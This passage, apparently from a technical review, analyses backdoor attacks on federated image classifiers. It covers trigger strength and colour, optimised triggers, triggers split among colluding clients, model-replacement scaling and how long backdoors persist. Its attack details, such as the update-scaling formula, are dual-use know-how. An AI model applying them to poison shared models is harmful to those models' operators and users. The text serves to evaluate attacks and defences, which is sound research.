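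The scores from the section on labels suggest why the order matters. Suppose an image's true class scores 10 higher than the target class, and training continues until the trigger adds 11 to the target's score. If the model learned this from a wave of strength 100 and responds in proportion to strength, a wave of strength 20 adds only 2.2, and the true class still wins. If it learned from a wave of strength 10, a wave of strength 20 adds 22, and the target class wins. Real networks respond only roughly in proportion, but the thesis gives some direct evidence for this explanation. When the model was trained at strength 10 and tested at 80, a small group of values in its last layer rose to between 40 and 60. When the strengths were reversed, hardly any value exceeded 20.

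The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. In another CIFAR-10 test, a model trained at strength 100 still had an ASR of about 60% when tested at 40, although the main experiment shows a complete failure even at 60. The attacker must have taken part in training unusually often. Each CIFAR-10 round used ten of 1,000 clients, so a randomly selected client would take part about once in 100 rounds, but the ASR in some tests reached 100% within 15 rounds.

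Testing a trigger at only one strength is not enough to evaluate a backdoor. Poor light or fog could weaken a physical trigger below its training strength and make the backdoor appear harmless. A test that uses only the faint training trigger could also miss a backdoor that a bolder version would set off.

Weakening the trigger to hide it from people also made the malicious update more conspicuous to the server. On CIFAR-10, Shokri Kalisa used cosine distance to measure how much further the malicious update lay from the honest ones in direction. The gap was about 0.03 after training at strength 15 and about 0.08 at strength 3. According to the thesis, a network that can barely detect the trigger starts to link the ordinary features of the source images to the target label.

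### Sunglasses and a blue cap

A trigger can also be in plain view without looking suspicious. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath and colleagues used black sunglasses on faces and a small blue cap above stop signs as triggers. They added these objects to clean photographs with an image-editing model and discarded results with obvious flaws. The faces came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the model under attack had to classify their hair as black, blond, brown or grey. The malicious clients labelled every face with added sunglasses "black hair" and relabelled stop signs with the cap as priority signs.

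Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. Under plain FedAvg, Herath and colleagues compared ordinary training on the poisoned data with SABLE, their own attack, which also changes the training objective:

| Task | Network | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | ResNet-18 | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Hair colour | VGG-16 | 91.6% | 91.7% |
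| Traffic signs | VGG-16 | 96.6% | 100% |

Natural objects work as triggers, even without a special training objective. The experiments do not settle Herath and colleagues' argument that corner patches make defences look too strong, because both attacks used the same natural objects and neither was tested with a corner patch on the same task. The attackers also poisoned a large share of the data. On the face task, 300 of each malicious client's 1,000 images carried the trigger. These made up 7.5% of all training images, compared with 0.55% for the grid in Qin and colleagues' experiment.

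Common objects such as sunglasses are harder to use as triggers than a checkerboard because they appear in many honest photographs with correct labels, and these images would train the shared model against the backdoor. If the backdoor survived, ordinary blond people in sunglasses would set it off by accident, and a good validation set might expose the problem. A blue cap above a stop sign is rare enough to avoid both effects. All the objects in these tests were added digitally, so the results are weaker evidence about the physical world than Gu and colleagues' photograph of a real sign with a Post-it note.

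### The effect of colour alone

The same researchers then tested whether the colour of such an object matters (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026, *Color Matters*). They used the hair-colour task with ten clients, two of them malicious, and added either a mask or sunglasses to the faces, in black or white. Each malicious client held 300 stamped images, their 300 clean originals and 400 other clean images. The attackers tried to get black hair classified as blond in one set of tests and blond hair as black in the other. Within each comparison, only the object's colour changed.

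The tests were run first with ordinary poisoning and then with SABLE against Multi-Krum, which combines updates after leaving out those far from the rest. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) and its standard deviation.

| Setting | Object | Label change | Black object | White object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mask | Black to blond | 84.7 ± 11.1% | 91.7 ± 2.1% |
| Ordinary | Mask | Blond to black | 99.9 ± 0.3% | 91.3 ± 4.2% |
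| Ordinary | Sunglasses | Black to blond | 87.9 ± 4.4% | 94.1 ± 2.3% |
| Ordinary | Sunglasses | Blond to black | 96.6 ± 1.4% | 93.0 ± 1.1% |
| Multi-Krum | Mask | Black to blond | 71.8 ± 35.5% | 86.1 ± 11.1% |
| Multi-Krum | Mask | Blond to black | 99.8 ± 0.4% | 95.5 ± 0.8% |
| Multi-Krum | Sunglasses | Black to blond | 90.1 ± 2.6% | 96.9 ± 2.2% |
| Multi-Krum | Sunglasses | Blond to black | 97.7 ± 1.2% | 94.9 ± 1.2% |

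The colour closer to the target class had the higher ASR in all eight comparisons. The gap was between 2.8 and 7.0 percentage points in six comparisons, and 8.6 and 14.3 points in the other two, both with masks. The largest gap is the least reliable, because the ASR of the black mask varied by 35.5 points around its average. The consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any single gap, though the eight comparisons share data and are not fully independent.

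A likely reason is that a black mask adds dark pixels near the head, which the model may already weakly associate with black hair. Part of the gain would then come from ordinary colour cues rather than the backdoor. A clean model's error rate on the same stamped faces would help separate the two effects, but Herath and colleagues do not report it. Colour may also have helped in the earlier sunglasses test, which paired black glasses with the target "black hair".

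"A 3×3 patch" is therefore an incomplete description of a trigger, and a defence that stops one version may do less well against the same shape in another colour. This evidence doesn't show which colours would suit a checkerboard.

### Patterns computed from the model

The attacker chooses a grid, a blend or a pair of sunglasses before training begins. An optimised trigger depends on the model itself. The attacker computes a pattern that pushes images towards the target class and adjusts it as the shared model changes. Dao and colleagues compared their fixed patch with two such attacks under plain FedAvg. A3FL optimises a small patch, while IBA trains a second network to produce faint changes across the image. These are the average ASRs over the last 30 attack rounds:

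| Dataset | Fixed patch | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% |
| FEMNIST | 65.2% | 60.1% | 97.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the fixed patch and the A3FL patch were both 5×5 pixels, so trigger size cannot explain the 38.7-point gap. IBA was even stronger, although its pattern is much harder to see. On FEMNIST, the optimised patch had no advantage, which Dao and colleagues attribute to the small greyscale images, which leave little room for optimisation. A 4×4 greyscale patch has only 16 adjustable numbers, compared with 75 for a 5×5 colour patch. This explanation fits A3FL better than IBA, which can alter the whole image and still reached 97.6%.

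An optimised pattern can fool even a clean model, so these percentages can include successes that do not depend on the backdoor. The ASR on a clean model therefore matters more for optimised triggers than for fixed patches, which almost never fool a clean model.

Making an optimised trigger invisible can weaken it. The usual method caps how much any pixel can change. In *Venomancer*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that a cap tight enough to hide the pattern from people lowered the ASR considerably in federated training. They attribute this to the clients' uneven data and to the honest updates, which outnumber the malicious ones and dilute their effect. Their attack replaces the cap with a penalty for visible differences, which allows larger changes where they are less noticeable.

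Optimising the trigger requires access to the current shared model and extra computation on the malicious client. Dao and colleagues add that several attackers must keep their patterns consistent from round to round, which requires more communication. An attacker who can only add pictures to a phone's gallery cannot optimise a trigger, but can still use a checkerboard or a faint blend.

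## Splitting the pattern among several malicious clients

In a distributed backdoor attack, an attacker who controls several clients splits the trigger into pieces and trains each client on one piece. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed this design in *DBA* because the server in federated learning merges what separate clients have learned. They reported that it produced stronger and longer-lasting backdoors than training on the whole pattern. Experiments from 2026 suggest that most of this advantage came from using more malicious clients.

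### How the attack works

The whole trigger is the four-bar pattern described earlier, in white at the top left of the image. On CIFAR-10, each bar is one pixel high and six pixels wide, with three-pixel gaps between bars, so the 24 white pixels fit in a 15×5 area. On MNIST, the bars are four pixels wide and two pixels apart.

The mask formula for fixed triggers covers this attack too. Let $m_1$ to $m_4$ be the masks of the four bars and $p$ a white image. Malicious client $i$ stamps only its own bar,

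$$x'_i = (1 - m_i) \odot x + m_i \odot p$$

labels the stamped images "bird", and mixes them with clean, correctly labelled images in each batch. At test time the attacker uses the sum of the masks, $m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4$. The model then has to respond to a pattern that no client had in its training data.

Xie and colleagues tried two schedules. In the multi-shot attack, all four malicious clients took part in every round, alongside six randomly chosen honest clients. In the single-shot attack, each malicious client sent one update, scaled up by a factor of 100. On MNIST, the four clients sent these updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. They had to take turns because four scaled-up updates in the same round changed the shared model so much that it failed at its ordinary task.

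For comparison, a single attacker trained on the whole trigger. In the multi-shot attack, the split trigger had the higher ASR on all four datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of loan records). For the loan records, three attackers each altered two columns. In the single-shot attack, both versions started with a high ASR, but on MNIST the split trigger still had 89% after 50 rounds, against 21% for the whole one. The split attack also did better in multi-shot tests with other shapes, such as the letters "ICLR" and a pair of glasses cut into four parts.

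*DBA* also reported successes against robust aggregation. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) soon repeated both this finding and the previous claim as general properties of separate local patterns.

### Size, position and gap

Xie and colleagues also varied the trigger's geometry in the single-shot attack, changing one property at a time. Longer bars raised the ASR up to a point, after which extra pixels made little difference. On MNIST, single-pixel bars mostly failed. A lone attacker using all four of those pixels also did poorly, and its ASR fell below 10% within four rounds.

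To test position, they moved the pattern from the top left corner through the centre to the bottom right. On MNIST the attack worked near the corners and failed in the middle, where the digit is. They argue that the central pixels matter for ordinary classification, so honest training quickly overwrites what the attackers taught the model about them. They report 91.57% for the top left corner and 1.45% for the centre, 40 rounds after the attack. They call these figures main accuracy, but they are almost certainly attack success rates, since even random guessing would classify about 10% of digits correctly.

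The gap between the bars also affected the attack. With no gap, the attack still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the backdoor faded faster. With one bar in each corner of the image, the ASR was low on all three image datasets, both right after the attack and later. Xie and colleagues suggest that convolutional filters cover too small an area for the network to recognise bars so far apart as one trigger. This explanation assumes that the network learns the four bars as a single pattern.

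### Four attackers against one

The comparison behind the main claim changed two things at once. The distributed attack split the trigger, and it also used four attackers instead of one. Xie and colleagues tried to make the contest fair by matching the total number of altered pixels. Suppose the single attacker stamps 100 CIFAR-10 images with all 24 pixels, and each of the four attackers stamps 100 images with 6 pixels. Then

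$$1 \times 100 \times 24 = 4 \times 100 \times 6 = 2{,}400$$

The four attackers poison the same total number of pixels as the single attacker, but they have 400 poisoned images instead of 100. In the multi-shot attack, malicious clients also sent four of the ten updates in every round instead of one. Earlier experiments with the whole trigger showed that sending more malicious updates can help the attack considerably, even when the number of poisoned images hardly changes.

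*DBA* reports, in an appendix, a test in which a single attacker sent as many scaled-up updates as the distributed attackers combined, with its poison ratio cut in proportion. The split trigger did better on MNIST and the loan records, but the whole trigger did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. When the single attacker instead kept its poison ratio and used only a fraction of its data for each update, the split trigger lasted longer. Xie and colleagues cautioned that the test with the lower poison ratio was not entirely fair, because it let one client attack several times. They also noted that several clients could each use the whole trigger, but they did not test this.

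### When the server picks clients at random

Dao and colleagues did give both attacks the same number of malicious clients, selected at random, and the same total number of trigger pixels. Under plain FedAvg, the average ASR at the end of the attack was:

| Dataset | Whole patch | Split patch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 37.8% |
| FEMNIST | 65.2% | 0.2% |

They attribute the poor result to random selection. In the original multi-shot attack, all the pieces reached the server in every round. With random selection, some pieces may be missing for many rounds, and honest training weakens what the model has learned about them. Dao and colleagues report that the split attack became stronger and lasted longer when they made the attackers take part in the same rounds, but give no figures for that test.

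Random selection plausibly explains the CIFAR-10 result, since a round included only one malicious client on average. It fits FEMNIST less well, where the server picked 30 clients per round, so about three were malicious and only about 4% of rounds had none. The pieces arrived more regularly than on CIFAR-10, yet the attack failed completely. The comparison also doesn't control for a second difference, which is that each image stamped with a piece carried only a fraction of the patch's pixels.

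### Separating the split from the number of attackers

In November 2026, Lian and colleagues tested the two factors separately. None of the nineteen studies of coordinated backdoors they reviewed had compared a split trigger with the whole trigger used by the same attackers. They added this comparison, and their 875 federated training runs covered nine combinations of dataset and network.

The runs were paired. Within each pair, the clients, their data and the order in which the server selected them stayed the same, and only the attack changed. The main groups without a defence were:

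| Malicious clients | Pattern on each poisoned image | Malicious updates | Poisoned images | Trigger pixels in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four bars | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| 4 | All four bars | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | One bar, different for each client | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| 4 | Two bars, overlapping between clients | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The fractions are relative to four attackers who each use the whole trigger, and the single attacker's fractions are expected values under random selection. No design can match both the number of poisoned images and the number of trigger pixels. When the number of poisoned images is equal, the split attack has fewer trigger pixels. The control described earlier, which puts the whole trigger on a quarter of the images, matches the number of trigger pixels instead.

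Attackers sent ordinary-sized updates for either 200 rounds with random selection or 20 rounds in which every attacker took part. Honest clients then trained without them for another 100 rounds. The table shows the ASR of the whole trigger at the end of the 200-round window, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and network | One attacker, whole trigger | Four attackers, whole trigger | Four attackers, one bar each |
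|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 41.5% | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 29.9% | 94.4% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% | 81.1% | 75.4% |

A researcher who compared only the single attacker with the split attack would conclude that splitting is a great success, since it wins in five of the six rows. The column between them shows where the gain comes from. If $W_1$ and $W_4$ are the success rates of one and four attackers with the whole trigger, and $S_4$ is that of four attackers with one bar each, then

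$$S_4 - W_1 = (W_4 - W_1) + (S_4 - W_4)$$

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the total gain is 34.9 percentage points. Adding attackers contributes 35.5 points, and splitting contributes −0.6.

In every setting Lian and colleagues measured, adding attackers raised the average ASR, with gains of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The ASR also rose in every individual pair of runs. The largest gain came from using 14 attackers instead of one. With four attackers, the largest average gain was 64.6 points. The smallest gain occurred where a single attacker already reached about 92%, which left little room for improvement.

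Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both attacks were tuned equally well. Both extremes were measured after the 100 honest rounds. The range excludes the large drops in ASR on the small convolutional networks in the table. Those drops depended on how long the attackers trained.

### Smaller pieces need more local training

Lian and colleagues chose the number of local passes by testing the whole trigger, taking the smallest of two, four and six with which four attackers reached an ASR of 90%. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST that number was two, which was often too few for a single bar. The split attack tended to work almost fully or not at all, so its 36.0% average on MNIST mixes successes with complete failures.

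More passes removed most of the difference. This table shows how far the split trigger was ahead of (+) or behind (−) the whole trigger at the end of the attack, in percentage points, on the small convolutional networks:

| Local passes by malicious clients | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −56.1 | −53.8 |
| 4 | −11.2 | +0.3 |
| 6 | +1.6 | +0.8 |

A weaker signal probably explains the slow start. In the detector calculation used earlier for faint patterns, the response grows with the square root of the number of changed pixels. A 4-pixel bar therefore gives half the response of the full 16-pixel pattern, and the network needs more steps to learn the bar.

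The same effect may have contributed to the failure on FEMNIST, where Dao and colleagues also used a small convolutional network. They did not vary the amount of local training, so this is a guess.

### The original single-shot test with equal attackers

Lian and colleagues also reran the single-shot attack on CIFAR-10, with scaled-up updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. Every version reached an ASR of 90% to 98% after the last malicious update. After 100 honest rounds, the ASR was 8.5 points higher for the four attackers with one bar each than for a single attacker who had sent one update. This reproduces the advantage reported in *DBA*.

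Four attackers who each used the whole trigger, however, scored 22.8 points higher than the same single attacker. The split attack scored 12.8 points lower than those four on average, and lower in every run. A lone attacker who sent four updates, all with the whole trigger, scored 6.1 points below the four attackers and 6.7 points above the split attack. In this setting, the number of malicious updates explains the original result, and splitting the trigger weakened the backdoor.

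### What the model learns from separate pieces

Dao and colleagues describe a distributed backdoor as one that activates only when all the necessary pieces are present. To test this, Lian and colleagues measured the ASR for each of the 15 combinations of the four bars. No model met their criterion for needing the complete trigger, which was an ASR of at least 80% for the whole pattern and at most 20% for every smaller combination.

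After split training, the most effective single bar typically worked almost as well as the whole trigger:

| Measure | Trained on one bar each | Trained on the whole trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Best single bar's ASR as a share of the whole trigger's (median) | 86% | 19% |
| Points the whole trigger adds to the best single bar (median) | 13.2 | 76.0 |
| Models in which one bar alone reached 80% | 19 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

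The shares in the first row cover only models in which the whole trigger reached an ASR of at least 50%. If the whole trigger had an ASR of 90%, a share of 86% would mean an ASR of 77% for the best single bar, and a share of 19% would mean an ASR of 17%.

The earlier example with class scores helps explain the difference. The true class led by 10, so the trigger had to add 11 to the target's score. If the attackers train on the whole trigger, the four bars only have to add 11 together, or 2.75 each, so a single bar leaves the true class well ahead. An attacker who trains on one bar has to make that bar add 11 by itself. None of that attacker's images contains a second bar, so the network can't learn from them to check for the others.

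Averaging with honest updates then weakens each bar's effect. If each bar still adds 3 points to the target class's score, no single bar changes the prediction, but all four together add 12 points and change it to the target class. If the attackers keep poisoning until each bar adds more than 10 points, any one bar can trigger the backdoor. Real networks don't add up scores this neatly, but the example shows how a pattern that no client trained on can work better than its parts, even if the network hasn't learned it as a unit.

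The number of attack rounds may also explain why these results differ from those in *DBA*. Xie and colleagues showed MNIST digits that their model classified correctly with any single bar and as "2" only with all four. Two of these examples came from a model only six rounds into the attack. Lian and colleagues measured their models after 20 or 200 attack rounds, which gave single bars more time to become effective.

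An evaluation that uses only the whole trigger is incomplete. After split training on CIFAR-10, a single bar may be enough to activate the backdoor, even though it covers only 6 of the image's 1,024 pixels (0.6%).

### The layout can reverse the result

In the experiments so far, the bars were close together, as in *DBA*. Lian and colleagues then moved the same four bars to the corners of the image and repeated the comparison with four attackers in each group. The table shows the split trigger's lead over the whole trigger in percentage points.

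| Dataset and network | Close together, end of attack | Close together, 100 rounds later | In the corners, end of attack | In the corners, 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6 | −9.6 | +7.1 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7 | −16.5 | +5.8 | +10.0 |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −1.2 | −7.0 | +6.8 | +18.5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | −1.2 | −1.3 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

With the bars in the corners, the split trigger outperformed the whole trigger in every run of all four settings. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it led by 3.8 points after the honest rounds in an intermediate layout with bars 8 pixels apart. Moving the bars from the compact layout to the corners raised ASR after 100 honest rounds by 28.5 points for the split attack but by only 2.3 points for the whole-trigger attack. The split attack also led by 29.0 points when both attacks used the same number of trigger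 pixels.

Splitting can therefore help, but this result contradicts the gap test in *DBA*, where the corner layout did badly. The schedule may explain the difference, since Xie and colleagues used a few scaled-up updates, while the attackers in the 2026 corner tests sent ordinary updates over 200 rounds. The gap test also compared the split trigger only with itself in other layouts, so it does not show how four attackers with the whole trigger would have done in the corners.

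The network and the amount of training also matter. The split trigger in the corners trailed by about 63 points on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at the end of the attack on the small convolutional networks, with two local passes. Lian and colleagues did not repeat this test with more passes. Too little training cannot explain the failure in *DBA*, where the attackers made ten passes on MNIST.

It is also unclear why moving the bars to the corners helped on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The move changed both the distance between the bars and their distance from the image edges, and no experiment has varied the two separately.

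### Overlapping pieces

Some later attacks give each client more than one piece. Liu and colleagues call theirs the full combination backdoor attack (FCBA). It uses every combination of the four pieces except none and all, and assigns each combination to a different malicious client:

$$\binom{4}{1} + \binom{4}{2} + \binom{4}{3} = 4 + 6 + 4 = 2^4 - 2 = 14$$

Clients with two or three pieces are meant to also teach the model how those pieces appear together. A trigger cut into $m$ pieces requires $2^m - 2$ malicious clients, so five pieces need 30 clients and nine need 510. In *SADBA*, Feng, Lai and colleagues consider this impractical in large systems and instead spread a sample of the combinations evenly over however many clients the attacker controls.

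FCBA's backdoors outlasted those of the four-client attack, but FCBA also sent 14 malicious updates instead of four. Liu and colleagues ran two controls that used single pieces of the trigger, both with 14 rounds of poisoning and the same total number of altered pixels. Spreading the poison over more rounds made the original four clients' backdoor last longer, while the effect of using 14 clients varied between datasets. Neither control gave the whole trigger to all 14 clients.

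Lian and colleagues made that comparison without scaling up the updates. The combinations outperformed the whole trigger in every run, but the gain was much smaller than that from using 14 attackers instead of one. The figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Time of measurement | Gain from 14 attackers instead of one | Further gain from combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | End of attack | 48.7 | 1.0 |
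| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100 rounds later | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | End of attack | 74.5 | 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 100 rounds later | 83.4 | 1.9 |

Overlap also helped with only four attackers. When each client stamped two bars, each shared with another client, ASR on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds was 10 to 14 points higher than with one bar per client. This was about as high as with the whole trigger, using half as many trigger pixels.

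### How far the results reach

The evidence that extra attackers matter is strong, because the effect was large and appeared in every pair of runs. The smaller effects of splitting are less certain. Each setting had five pairs, and if splitting made no difference, all five would still point the same way with a probability of

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

This is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Agreement between several settings makes a chance result less likely, but the settings are not independent because they share some data and runs.

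Lian and colleagues planned 510 of the 875 runs in advance. Twenty of the planned runs crashed, all with a defence in use, so the results reported here are unaffected. The team added the other 365 runs after seeing the main results and describes them as exploratory. These include the corner-layout, 14-attacker and single-shot runs, and those with additional local passes. The evidence that splitting can help is therefore weaker than the evidence about the number of attackers.

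All the experiments used image classification, FedAvg and patches cut into four pieces. They do not show what happens when attackers split a blended picture or optimise the pieces during training.

### A checklist for evaluators

Lian and colleagues turned their findings into a list of what a study of several cooperating attackers should report:

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers, and how many took part in each round | To separate extra attackers from the way they cooperate |
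| The full poisoning budget, and whether the compared attacks match in updates or pixels | To make split and whole triggers comparable |
| A whole-trigger attack with the same attackers and layout | To measure the effect of splitting alone |
| Position and spacing of the pieces, and the attackers' local passes | Because either can change the result |
| ASR for single pieces and smaller combinations | To find out what the model has learned |
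| ASR after a period with only honest clients | To distinguish a lasting backdoor from one that needs constant poisoning |
| Clean accuracy at each point of measurement | To rule out a model that no longer works |
| Number of malicious updates that a defence accepted | To show what the defence let through |
| ASR for single pieces when a defence is in use | To check that no piece still works |

They also ask for comparisons with strong single-attacker methods and for results from each run, because averages hide attacks that either work or fail completely.

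Current practice falls well short of this. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen papers from major security and machine-learning conferences that used the distributed attack to test a defence or as a baseline for a new attack. Four did not state how many clients carried out the attack, and eight did not explain whether these clients took part in every round or only when the server selected them. None of the fifteen tested the pieces of the pattern individually.

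## What happens to the backdoor during averaging and after poisoning stops

No matter how the attackers divide the trigger, the server averages their updates with everyone else's, which immediately weakens the backdoor. Honest clients then continue training the averaged model, which gradually weakens the backdoor further over many rounds.

### Dilution

Including the server learning rate $\eta$ turns the equal-weight averaging rule into

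$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

With $\eta = 1$ and ten clients in the round, averaging shrinks one malicious update to a tenth of its size. Suppose the malicious client's training always ends at the same backdoored weights $X$, and the other nine clients send no change. Each malicious update then closes a tenth of the gap between the shared model and $X$, leaving $0.9^r$ of the original gap after $r$ updates. Closing half the gap takes seven updates, and closing 90% takes 22. A client that takes part in every tenth round would need about 220 rounds to send 22 updates, and real honest clients would move the model back away from $X$ in the meantime.

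Bagdasaryan and colleagues say this kind of poisoning is very slow even when the server often selects the attacker. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, a single client succeeded with it, but that client had 100 turns.

### Model replacement

An attacker who controls the client's software can offset the averaging by enlarging the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues derived the necessary factor by asking what the attacker must send for the next shared model to be exactly $X$. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ in the formula above and solving for the malicious update $\Delta_m$ gives

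$$\Delta_m = \frac{K}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k$$

The attacker does not know the honest updates and leaves out the last term. The server's averaging then produces

$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k$$

The shared model becomes the attacker's model plus the honest clients' contributions from that round. In the toy example from the first section, the malicious client multiplies its change of +0.50 by ten. The trigger's weight rises to (9 × −0.01 + 5.00) / 10 = 0.491, compared with 0.041 without scaling.

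The factor depends on how the server combines updates, and is 10 for a plain average of ten updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 100 because their server divided by the number of all clients (100), although only ten took part in each round. If the server weights clients by the size of their datasets, the factor is the total number of images held by the clients in the round divided by the number the attacker holds, as *Attack of the Tails* (2020) explains.

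Because $X$ replaces the whole model, it must also do the ordinary task well, which is hard to achieve with a pixel-pattern backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had to train their pixel-pattern model on 20,000 clean images, or 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set, because with less data it classified most inputs as birds. The average client in their experiment held 500 images. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, also assume that the attacker has clean data from the true distribution, but concede that such data may be hard to obtain in practice.

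### Why it works best near convergence

The replacement is more exact when the term left over from honest clients' updates is smaller. Early in training, clients are learning common patterns, so their updates are large and point in similar directions. Once the model has nearly converged, the updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out.

Honest updates cancel only approximately, and sometimes they fail to cancel. They did not cancel in the experiments of *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), and the researchers replaced the theoretical factor with an adjustable one. The attack needed a higher factor when the clients' data were more alike. Clients with similar data may agree more closely on how to change the model, so their updates counteract the attacker's more strongly, but the paper's results do not establish this.

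Timing also affects how long the backdoor lasts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same backdoor in a word-prediction model at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, but those planted after round 1,000 lasted a long time. Liu and colleagues saw the same tendency with image triggers. Attacking before convergence lowered the ASR on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, both right after the attack and later, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also grew more slowly. A late attack is realistic because operators often keep training a model after deploying it.

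### A large update is easy to notice

Scaling multiplies the length, or norm, of the update by the same factor:

$$\|\Delta_m\| = \frac{K}{\eta}\,\|X - w_t\|$$

Sun and colleagues trained a digit classifier on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round and a scaling factor of about 30. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a norm below 2. A malicious client whose local training moved the weights by only 0.33 would, after scaling, send an update with a norm of 10, five times that level. The server can see this norm if it receives individual updates, but not under secure aggregation.

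A smaller factor makes the update less conspicuous but moves the model only part of the way to $X$. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction test, factors below 100 still gave high backdoor accuracy, and factors above 100 did not harm the main task. In Liu and colleagues' image experiments, the ASR rose with the factor and then levelled off, but at very large values it fell to 0% because the oversized updates had broken the model.

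### One large update or many small ones

Dao and colleagues tested their fixed pattern under plain FedAvg as both a single-shot attack, with scaled-up updates in one round, and a multi-shot attack, with ordinary updates over 300 rounds. The multi-shot figures are averages over the last 30 rounds.

| Dataset | Single-shot, scaled | Multi-shot, unscaled |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 87.6% | 65.2% |

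The 41-point gap on CIFAR-10 mostly reflects the effect of scaling. The attackers changed the size of their updates along with the schedule, so the gap doesn't show that a short attack is better than a long one.

Lian and colleagues varied only the attack schedule. Under each schedule, four attackers using the whole trigger sent about 80 ordinary-sized updates in total. The attackers were either selected at random over 200 rounds or all forced into each of 20 consecutive rounds. The table shows the ASR before and after the 100 honest rounds that followed.

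| Dataset and network | Random: end of attack | Random: 100 rounds later | Forced: end of attack | Forced: 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.0% | 53.2% | 92.0% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81.1% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 35.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 94.4% | 79.3% | 98.5% | 43.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 97.8% | 96.1% | 99.8% | 85.1% |

Forced participation produced a stronger backdoor at first but a weaker one later. On MNIST, the ASR after the honest rounds was also lower with forced participation. An evaluator who measured only at the end of the attack would therefore rank the two schedules incorrectly.

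One possible reason is that under random participation about two thirds of the rounds had no malicious client. A backdoor with a high ASR at the end of that window had already survived many stretches of honest training, while the forced backdoor had not survived any. Liu and colleagues' finding that a backdoor lasts longer when the attackers spread the same poison over more rounds gives some support to this explanation. Neither experiment isolates the cause, and the random schedule also trained the model for ten times as many rounds before the measurement.

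Sun and colleagues compared random selection with a fixed schedule in which one attacker appeared at regular intervals. The fixed schedule was only slightly more effective. Their attackers kept returning throughout training, so this comparison is little evidence of how much of the backdoor remains after attackers leave.

### Measuring persistence

Persistence is how much of the backdoor remains after the last malicious update, while only honest clients train. Lian and colleagues distinguish it from exposure, their term for attack success measured while poisoning continues. Twelve of the nineteen studies of coordinated attacks they reviewed reported no period of purely honest training, so the high success rates in those twelve are evidence of exposure only.

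Dao and colleagues measure persistence by lifespan, the number of rounds for which the ASR stays above 50%. After the multi-shot attack, the fixed pattern's lifespan was 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 48 rounds on FEMNIST, even though the backdoor started from a higher ASR on FEMNIST. If the averages from the end of the attack are taken as starting points, the ASR fell by about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 15 on FEMNIST over those lifespans, so it fell roughly ten times as fast on FEMNIST.

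Because of the 50% threshold, a backdoor's lifespan depends heavily on its starting ASR. If a backdoor loses 1% of its current ASR per round, its lifespan is 68 rounds when it starts at 100%, 9 when it starts at 55%, and 0 when it starts at 49%. Dao and colleagues' split trigger on CIFAR-10 had a lifespan of 0 because its ASR never rose above 46.1%, so this figure doesn't measure how quickly the backdoor faded. The optimised trigger IBA reached 299 rounds, which shows only that it outlasted the 300-round test.

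The figure of 263 rounds is also not fixed for small patches on CIFAR-10. In Lian and colleagues' random-participation test, which also used ResNet-18 and plain FedAvg, the ASR fell by 34 points in 100 rounds. Their model had trained for 450 rounds before the attack, while Dao and colleagues' model had trained for 2,000. The two experiments also differed in their triggers, number of attackers and local training.

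A single late measurement can also mislead, because it may fall in a temporary dip that a curve over many rounds would reveal. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' single-shot tests with unusual cars, backdoor accuracy reached almost 100%, dropped, and then rose again without further poisoning. They suggest that the attacker, using a low learning rate, had found a backdoored model very close to the current one, surrounded by models without the backdoor. In their explanation, the honest clients' larger steps first moved the shared model away from the backdoored one, and later training brought it back.

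### The server's learning rate

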